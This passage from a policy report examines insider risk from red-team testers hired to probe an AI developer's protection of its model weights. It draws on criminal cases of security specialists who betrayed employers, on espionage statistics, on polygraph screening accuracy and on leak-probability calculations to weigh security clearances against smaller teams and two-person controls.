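A developer can also schedule the test shortly before it replaces its monitoring system. If the replacement is planned for the autumn, a summer test can guide the design, and by winter much of what the testers know about blind spots will be wrong. The new system will have its own blind spots, and the developer's staff and AI agents should do as much of the work of finding them as they can, because rehiring the first team would bring its knowledge up to date and hiring another would add more outsiders.

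## Cases of trusted security specialists who turned

The precautions described so far assume that a tester who has passed every check may still betray the client. In four recent US criminal cases, people trusted with security betrayed their employers or clients. None was a red-team tester at an AI developer, and there appears to be no public case involving one. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief may go unnoticed, and the developer and the testing firm have little reason to announce a theft.

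Court papers describe what these specialists had access to and what they did with it, so the cases are good evidence of how vetting and other controls fail. They can't show how often specialists turn, because they leave out those who stayed honest and those who stole but were never caught.

### The manager who oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that finds software flaws and writes tools to exploit them. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025. He sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, under contracts worth up to $4 million, and received $1.3 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

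Peter Williams's CV would have reassured most private employers. He worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). His team there searched products such as firewalls and encryption devices for hidden flaws before the government used them on classified networks (Zetter Zero Day, *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*). In 2016 he joined one of the companies that later became Trenchant.

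It is less clear whether he held a security clearance while he was stealing, so citing him as an example of a cleared insider is a guess. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention a clearance, and neither does Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, which draws on court documents. The Australian agency almost certainly vetted him when he worked there, but that doesn't mean any government was still checking on him in 2022. As an Australian citizen, he wouldn't normally have qualified for a US clearance.

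A check in 2016 could hardly have caught Williams, because his motive arose after he was hired on both the defense's and the prosecutors' accounts. Williams told the court that his depression and anxiety began in early 2020, and his brother wrote that he was under heavy financial pressure when he committed the crimes. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over those years and wanted a more luxurious life.

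Rechecking his finances might not have helped much either. The broker paid in cryptocurrency, which Williams moved through several accounts before converting it to ordinary money. He spent more than $715,000 on holidays between 2022 and 2025, but he earned more than $775,000 in 2024 alone, so his colleagues may not have found the spending odd.

Williams also had far more access than most employees. Trenchant kept its tools on an "air-gapped" network, which had no internet connection, and he had "super user" rights that let him see all the network's data, activity and logs. He copied tools onto a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then used his own computer to remove anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent the files to the broker.

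His lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products that Trenchant could have sold to any customer. The Justice Department said they were meant only for the US government and selected allies. If the tools were unclassified, Trenchant was in much the same position as an AI developer, whose secrets may be extremely useful to a hostile state without being classified.

Trenchant did hold an internal inquiry, but it put Williams in charge of the person conducting it.

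| Date | What Williams did | What his employer and the FBI did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Contacted the broker as "John Taylor" and agreed to sell a first tool for about $240,000 | – |
| December 2023 | Signed a $2 million contract for another tool | – |
| October 2024 | Became general manager | The FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools; Trenchant began an inquiry under Williams |
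| November 2024 | Remained in his job | Trenchant gave the FBI its results; the FBI pursued its own investigation |
| February 2025 | Suspended a developer in a video call | Trenchant seized the developer's devices and later fired him |
| June 2025 | Signed a $500,000 contract and sent the broker another tool | The FBI was still investigating |
| July 2, 2025 | Told FBI agents how an insider could have taken the code | The FBI interviewed him for the first time |
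| August 6, 2025 | Confessed | The FBI confronted him with its evidence |

The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had used one of its devices to go online. The developer Trenchant fired told the news site TechCrunch that he built iPhone tools and had no access to the Chrome tools the company suspected him of leaking. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for what Williams had done.

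The method he described to the FBI in July, copying code from the secure network to an external drive, was the one he had used himself. The Justice Department said his dealings with the broker continued after that interview. According to Zetter Zero Day's chronology, he had sent the last tool a few days before the interview, so apparently only the payments continued. He moved the first instalment into his bank account in August and expected two more.

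The Justice Department estimated Trenchant's losses at $35 million, and prosecutors accused neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. Williams kept selling even after he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. A developer whose red-team findings leak should not assume that only one government has them.

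Trenchant could have made the theft much harder by requiring a second person's approval before anyone copied files to a portable drive. It could also have sent copies of the logs to someone Williams didn't control. The 30 months between his first sale and the FBI's warning suggest that nobody was watching his activity closely enough, though the public accounts don't describe Trenchant's monitoring in detail.

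The inquiry needed a leader who didn't report to anyone with access to the stolen tools. In the hypothetical engagement, the manager who approves the final report and the developer's senior security engineer can both see every finding, so neither should investigate a leak or choose who does. The contract could name an outside investigator in advance and require the firm to hand over its access records.

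### The negotiator who worked for both sides

Companies hit by ransomware, software that locks their files until they pay, often hire specialists to help. Ryan Goldberg managed that kind of work at Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with attackers for victims at DigitalMint, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. They and Angelo Martino, another DigitalMint negotiator, carried out ransomware attacks of their own in 2023.

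Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025, and Martino in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. The announcement doesn't describe any checks the men had passed. Presumably their employers had at least looked at their experience, which was real and which the men then used against other companies.

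The three got their ransomware from the criminal group ALPHV, or BlackCat, in return for 20 percent of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which left roughly $320,000 for each of them. They also caused the leak of patients' data from a doctor's office.

Martino also betrayed his own clients by giving the attackers confidential information from his negotiations, including how much the clients were prepared to pay and their insurance limits. Five companies that had hired DigitalMint lost a combined $75.3 million, CyberScoop reports. Martino received 70 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, while Goldberg and Martin each received four years.

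The Justice Department did not say in these announcements what first led investigators to the men. Access records alone would probably not have exposed Martino, because a negotiator has good reason to open a client's file and can easily remember an insurance limit without copying it. A second negotiator reading his official messages might not have caught him either, because he dealt with the attackers through back channels.

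Martino's clients could have protected themselves better by telling him less. A company can withhold its insurance limit from its negotiator and authorise one offer at a time. The negotiator then has less information to sell, though the company may lose some good advice. An AI developer makes a similar tradeoff when it divides the route to the weights among several testers, which weakens the test but limits what a dishonest tester could sell.

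It is harder to think of a control that would have stopped the attacks on companies that weren't clients. Goldberg and Martin used a criminal group's software, so their employers' logs might have contained no trace of the attacks. Similarly, a tester could finish an eight-week job and attack the developer months later, using ordinary criminal tools and what they remember. The developer's best protection is to have fixed the weaknesses by then.

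### A background check that went back seven years

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers. Muneeb was sentenced to 39 months in prison and Sohaib to 24. Opexus nevertheless hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. The Washington company supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores data for some of them.

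Opexus told CyberScoop that both twins had passed a seven-year background check (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*). Their convictions were more than eight years old by then, but a web search for either name would have found news coverage of the crimes.

Even a search covering only the seven years before Opexus hired Muneeb should have raised a question about him. It would have reached back to October 2016, when he was about a year into his 39-month sentence. A careful comparison of his CV with employers' records should have shown either a gap or a job he hadn't held.

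Opexus has since extended its standard background check to ten years. That would have revealed both brothers' convictions when they applied, but it would miss convictions from the same date if someone applied today. To learn about older hacking offences, a developer should ask applicants about them directly and search further back where the law allows.

Opexus also held a federal certification for cloud services that requires companies to have policies for screening staff, as Senator Bill Cassidy noted in a letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2026). A red-team firm could similarly be accredited and still employ someone a better search would have ruled out.

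The brothers began abusing their access before anyone at Opexus knew about their past. On February 1, 2025, Sohaib looked up and gave Muneeb the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to a Justice Department release republished by HUD OIG, the housing department's watchdog. Somebody then used it to get into that person's email. Prosecutors also accused Muneeb of copying about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network.

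Opexus discovered Sohaib's conviction that month, though it hasn't explained how, and fired both brothers in an online meeting on February 18. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection at about 4:50 p.m. He tried to get in five minutes later and failed, but Muneeb's connection still worked.

At 4:56 he started deleting government databases, and within an hour he had deleted about 96. He asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. That evening he copied 1,805 files from his company laptop, which he still had, to a USB drive. Three days later an accomplice wiped both brothers' laptops.

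Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, and the court has scheduled his sentencing for December 16, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm.

A longer background check could have kept the brothers out. Even after hiring them, Opexus could have saved the databases by disabling both accounts before the meeting. A developer that learns something alarming about a tester during an engagement should therefore cut off the tester's accounts and lock the laptop before explaining why. If the tester turns out to be innocent, the developer will have lost a few hours of work.

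It should do the same for anyone particularly close to that tester until it knows more. The twins' case is another reason the second person who approves a risky step should come from the developer, because the developer may not know that two testers from the same firm are related.

### The specialist who switched on the monitoring

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the insider-threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. He had passed much stricter checks than a private employer can run. He held a Top Secret clearance and had access to special access programmes, which further restrict who may see their secrets, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*.

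Part of his job was to turn on monitoring of users of the agency's systems, including colleagues under secret internal investigation (Anderson, 2025, *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made*). He therefore knew whom the agency was watching and probably much of what the monitoring could record.

In March 2025 Laatsch sent an email denouncing the Trump administration and offering classified information to a "friendly foreign government", according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, names the country as Germany. An undercover FBI agent took up his offer. Laatsch copied classified material from his workspace and left it at an agreed place for the agent to collect.

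His own email started the investigation. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* records that FBI agents arrested him that May. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026.

Continuous vetting relies on records, so it is poorly suited to detecting that someone has lost faith in the government. A search for ties to China or Russia would also have missed Laatsch, because he chose a friendly country. The Americans in Project Raven likewise worked for a US partner, although their motive was better pay. A tester might be just as willing to help an ally or a campaign group as a hostile state, so a developer should tell testers plainly that they may not share its secrets with any of these.

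Better control of the DIA's monitoring might have helped, but the public accounts don't establish whether Laatsch misused it. They do show why someone else should watch the people who run such systems. On the invented engagement, the control team relies on software to flag suspicious activity by the testers. Whoever writes the software's rules can make it ignore a particular person or folder, so a second employee should approve every change.

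### Who noticed first

Employers' monitoring did little to expose the insiders in these cases. The FBI warned Trenchant about its missing tools, Laatsch gave himself away, and a customer's complaint exposed the HackerOne employee. Opexus fired the Akhters over an old conviction, not the password theft.

Criminal cases overrepresent thefts that monitoring failed to stop, so they aren't evidence that monitoring is useless. When software blocks an employee's first attempt to copy a file, the company may quietly dismiss the person without the public ever hearing about it.

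These cases probably also overrepresent careless criminals and buyers who attract attention. Williams's tools came to the FBI's attention after they had reached a foreign broker, and a broker makes money by finding more customers. A foreign intelligence service that bought a red team's findings would have good reason to keep them secret until it was ready to steal the weights. The developer's only early warning could then be the fictitious server names in each reader's copy of the red team's report, which would work only if the spies tried to connect to one.

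## Whether cleared status lowers the risk

Laatsch held a Top Secret clearance when he offered secrets to a foreign government, but one case can't show whether cleared people betray secrets less often than others. A clearance could lower the risk in three ways. The government might select more trustworthy people, cleared people might behave better because they have a clearance to lose, or the government might notice when one of them becomes a threat. Only the first may apply to a former intelligence operator on a private job.

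### Selecting better people

The government selected the tester before the developer met them, so any benefit from that selection lasts beyond the tester's government career. At its best, selection stops someone who already works for a foreign service. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), describes Glenn Shriver, a young American who took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers while he applied to the State Department and the CIA. He lied about them on his CIA application. US authorities arrested him in 2010, after his final interviews and before he had seen any classified documents.

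The same process missed Kendall Myers, whom Cuba had recruited years before he became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance. He spied for about three decades. The process also missed Ana Montes, who trained with Cuban intelligence in 1985 and later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba.

Selection also becomes less informative with time. Of the 67 people in Herbig's study who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 34 were at least 40 years old. If an operator passed an investigation at 24, left the government at 32 and is now 41, the government approved a much younger person with different debts, friends and grievances.

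### Deterring people whose secrets aren't classified

Testers can go to prison for misusing their access whether or not they hold a clearance. A red team's findings about an AI developer are usually not classified, so the main laws against selling them would be those on trade secrets. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. Computer-crime law clearly covers a tester who gets back in through an old backdoor, but it is a poor fit for a tester who only describes from memory what the developer let them see.

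Espionage law might also apply. As Herbig explains, the main statutes date from 1917, before the United States had a standard system of classification, and they protect "national defense" information. Prosecutors could argue that the defences of a frontier model qualify, though a developer shouldn't rely on that argument. Prosecutors can also charge someone with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, even if the information the person passed on was public. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman who sent North Korea publicly available reports on US policy, went to prison for two years after pleading guilty to that offence and to customs violations.

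A clearance adds a career penalty to the legal penalties under these laws. ClearanceJobs describes eligibility as a career asset that can survive a change of job, so a tester who may want government work again has a reason to protect it. But a large bribe could easily be worth more than the clearance. Suppose a clearance would add $25,000 a year to a tester's pay for 20 years, for a total of $500,000. If the tester thinks there is a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $50,000, which probably won't deter someone who is willing to risk prison.

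The career penalty may do more to prevent small breaches, such as keeping a copy of the report as a template for the next client. Prosecutors would rarely pursue this, but it could count against a clearance holder under the government's guideline on protected information. The government must first learn of the breach, so the contract should let the developer report a serious one to the office that sponsors the tester's clearance, if there is one.

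A developer can also deter uncleared testers by telling them how espionage usually turns out. Christopher Boyce, who stole documents for the Soviet Union from the defence contractor TRW, told senators in 1985 that he had attended company security briefings while he was already spying. He dismissed the briefer's tales of seduction and huge payoffs as "James Bond lunacy" and said he had felt only fear and depression. Herbig's figures would make a better briefing. In the most recent group, 34 of the 50 people whose payment is known received nothing, and 63 of the 66 whose sentence is known went to prison. These figures leave out spies who were never caught, and a tester might notice that.

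### Watching them afterwards

Continuous vetting covers more than arrests and debts. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that it also checks for foreign travel and suspicious financial activity. An unexplained trip or a large deposit could therefore start an inquiry, but the records checked would not show that a tester had photographed a network map. People in the system must also report certain changes in their own lives and any worrying behaviour by others, so testers on a currently cleared team have some duty to report on one another. Those reports go to the government, so the developer's contract needs to require similar reports to the developer.

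Government monitoring has caught spies. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led to surveillance and his arrest in November 1996. But self-reporting depends on the employee's honesty. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance at US Pacific Command, was required to report his contacts with foreigners. He listed his Chinese girlfriend under a masculine version of her name, and gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence.

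Investigators may also be slow to reach a tester's case. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the backlog of continuous-vetting alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026.

Many people who can truthfully say they are eligible for a clearance have left the jobs that required one. ClearanceJobs reported that about 5.5 million people in the Pentagon's records were eligible by early fiscal year 2026, but more than 3 million of them had no current access to classified information. The Performance Accountability Council notes that these records leave out four intelligence agencies and include people who have left but remain eligible. Some of the 3 million are still in continuous vetting, but a former operator without a sponsor soon drops out of it and then has no security office to report to.

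Monitoring would have to continue for years after the test, for as long as a tester's knowledge is useful. Herbig counted ten people who had no clearance when they began spying but relied on their memory of classified information. One was Robert Hoffman, a submarine specialist who retired from the US Navy in 2011. Within about a year he had written down secrets from memory for FBI agents posing as Russians, and he was sentenced to 30 years in prison. Such memories can stay valuable for a long time. The Russians paid $47,000 for what Nicholson remembered from the mid-1990s, which he began selling through his son in 2006 while in prison.

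### What 209 espionage cases can show

Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related crimes between 1947 and 2015. Researchers coded each person's job, clearance and motives from press reports, books and other open sources. Most of the 209 were convicted, but the study also includes people who defected, died or pleaded guilty to lesser charges, if the evidence of espionage was clear.

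| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Held no clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Clearance status unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Worked for a government contractor | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Only or main motive was money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Only or main motive was loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
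| Only or main motive was a grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 |

In total, 138 of the 209, or 66 percent, held a clearance when they began. The share was 72 percent among the 186 who committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which means passing, or trying to pass, controlled national security information to a foreign government.

If we assume that between 1990 and 2015 roughly 4 million Americans held clearances on average and 200 million adult citizens did not, then with 37 cleared spies and 29 uncleared ones, a cleared person would be about 60 times as likely to spy. This doesn't show that clearances fail, and the background investigation obviously didn't make anyone disloyal. The rate was higher because cleared people had secrets that a foreign government wanted, which most other Americans didn't have.

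The two groups are also hard to compare because they overlap. Of the 62 people without a clearance, 22 relied on an accomplice who had access to classified information or remembered some. Shriver, one of the vetting system's successes, is also counted among the 62 uncleared spies.

A fair comparison would need two groups with access to the same secrets, only one of which had passed a clearance investigation. Governments don't give uncleared people this access, because clearances exist to prevent it. Even if they did, researchers could count only the spies who were caught. Clearances might look less effective than they are if monitoring exposes a larger share of cleared spies, or more effective if trained intelligence officers are better at avoiding detection.

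The changes over time are also hard to interpret. The share of spies without a clearance rose from 18 to 43 percent, but Herbig attributes this partly to the study counting a wider range of crimes as espionage, including leaks and export violations. The share who worked for contractors roughly doubled to 21 percent, probably because the government hired many more contractors after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This increase doesn't show that contractors are less loyal than civil servants.

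The motives are more useful to a developer, though the researchers had to infer them from public accounts. Money was the main motive for 63 percent of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 37 percent of those who began later, when divided loyalty was almost as common. A credit check is unlikely to reveal divided loyalty. About 60 percent of the most recent group volunteered, so they may have had no suspicious foreign contact until they approached a buyer.

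### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US government, illustrates how hard it is to screen for something very rare. In its hypothetical example, 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Council thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate.

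Whoever runs the test has to choose how suspicious a result must look to count as a failure. The first two rows below are the Council's figures, and the last two follow from them.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,250 |

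At the strict setting, the test catches eight of the ten spies but also flags 16 percent of innocent employees, so the government would have to investigate 1,606 people to find those eight. The lenient setting gives the right answer for more than 99.5 percent of employees but misses eight of the ten spies.

The last row matters most to a private client, who meets only people who have passed. Before the test, each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Passing cuts this chance by about three-quarters at the strict setting, but by only a fifth at the lenient one. These figures are for polygraphs rather than clearance investigations, but the National Research Council says that the same limits apply to any screening method of similar accuracy. A clearance process that rejected only a small share of applicants would be closer to the lenient setting, so passing it would be weak evidence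 that someone is not a spy.

A developer that applied the strict setting to six honest testers would have a 65 percent chance of flagging at least one of them. If that happened, it would have to delay the test, replace an honest tester, or ignore the result. Routinely ignoring such results would make the check useless.

The same test is much more useful when there is already good reason to suspect someone. The Council calculated that if half of 10,000 criminal suspects were guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed the test would be guilty. Suppose the developer discovers a leak that must have come from exactly one of the six testers. At the strict setting, a tester who failed would have about a 50 percent chance of being the culprit, compared with 0.5 percent in the screening example. That would justify investigating the tester further, but not firing them.

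Supporters of screening can reply that catching spies is only part of the purpose. The Council accepted that polygraphs may deter violations, prompt confessions and discourage unsuitable people from applying. Even a lenient test could have these effects, as long as people don't know that almost everyone passes. A clearance process also combines several kinds of evidence, which ought to work better than any one of them. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to expect this but found no serious studies of it.

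Its review also has limits, because all 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and few resembled employee screening. Trained spies may also know how to beat a polygraph. Montes took practice polygraphs while preparing in Cuba.

### Better vetting or fewer people

If each of the six testers on the hypothetical team independently has a chance p of leaking the findings, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^6.

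Nobody knows p, but public cases suggest it is tiny for the average cleared person. In Herbig's most recent group, 37 cleared people began spying over a 26-year period, or about 1.4 a year. If 4 million people held clearances, that is one known case a year for every 2.8 million cleared people. Even if the true number of cases were ten times as high, a cleared person would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of becoming a spy over a 20-year career.

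Few of those 4 million knew how to reach something as valuable as frontier model weights. A tester could also leak by accident or through a hacked laptop, which Herbig's study doesn't cover. The 2 percent used earlier could therefore be much too high or somewhat too low, so the table uses several values. It compares vetting that halves p with an arrangement in which only three testers see all the findings.

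| Assumed p | Six people | Six people, p halved | Three people, same p | Three people, p halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.60% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 14.1% | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 46.9% | 26.5% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

The two middle columns are almost the same because (1 − p/2)² equals 1 − p + p²/4. When p is small, the last term hardly matters, so two people who each pose half the risk are about as safe as one who poses the full risk. That term gives better vetting a slight advantage, which grows as p rises.

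The calculation overstates the benefit of the smaller group because it assumes that the other three testers know nothing worth stealing. If each of them could do a quarter as much harm as someone who knows everything, the arrangement would reduce the expected harm by 37.5 percent, while halving p for all six would reduce it by 50 percent. Vetting would then be the better choice, provided it did halve p.

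A developer can count the people who have opened the full set of findings, but it can't measure how much, if at all, a clearance has lowered p, the risk from each person. If a clearance works only as well as the lenient polygraph and cuts p by a fifth, the combined risk from six people at 2 percent each falls from 11.4 to 9.2 percent. Removing one person from the team instead would lower it to 9.6 percent, a slightly smaller reduction.

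Neither measure reduces the risk from a weakness the testers share. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone hacks the firm's server and takes everything. If six people each pose a 2 percent risk, the total risk is 15.8 percent. Halving either the risk per person or the number of people lowers the total to 10.6 percent. Keeping the findings off the server lowers it to 11.4 percent, which is almost as large an improvement and doesn't require deciding whom to trust.

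### Should a developer insist on clearances?

The best reason to favour a cleared tester is that the government has already made checks that the developer can't. Its investigators can search intelligence files, and continuous vetting may reveal a foreign trip that nobody mentions to the developer. The tester's current sponsor pays for this, so even a small reduction in risk is worth having. A developer choosing between two equally skilled testers should therefore prefer the one with a current, monitored clearance.

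Thiergart and colleagues give this view some support by describing private vetting as "inherently limited", and they add that this weakness makes the two-person rule particularly important. But the rule also protects the weights from someone the government has wrongly cleared.

The case for preferring a cleared tester is much weaker if the clearance is no longer active. A developer should treat an inactive clearance as one good but ageing reference.

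Requiring clearances also excludes most foreign testers and any American whom nobody has sponsored, and a smaller pool could mean a weaker team. Suppose the rule cuts the chance of a leak from 11.4 to 5.9 percent, but the weaker team is ten percentage points more likely to miss an open route to the weights. If a leak and a missed route would do equal harm, the developer is worse off. Supporters could answer that the pool might not shrink much, because many of the best people for this work have held clearances. That may be true of former intelligence operators, but it is less likely for specialists in AI hardware or cloud systems.

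Critics can add that foreign services look for people with clearances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clearance halved the chance that a tester would accept an offer, from 10 to 5 percent, but doubled the chance of receiving one, from 10 to 20 percent. Then p would be 1 percent either way. The objection is weaker than it looks because recruiters want former operators for much the same reasons that a developer does. An uncleared tester who advertises work for AI developers would probably attract recruiters too.

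The strongest reason for caution is that a developer might relax its other security measures after hiring a cleared team. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could have the same effect. An AI developer could decide, for example, that cleared testers don't need separate notes or a limit on who sees the full report. If it lets six cleared people see everything instead of three uncleared ones, the clearances have to halve each person's risk just to keep the overall risk about the same.
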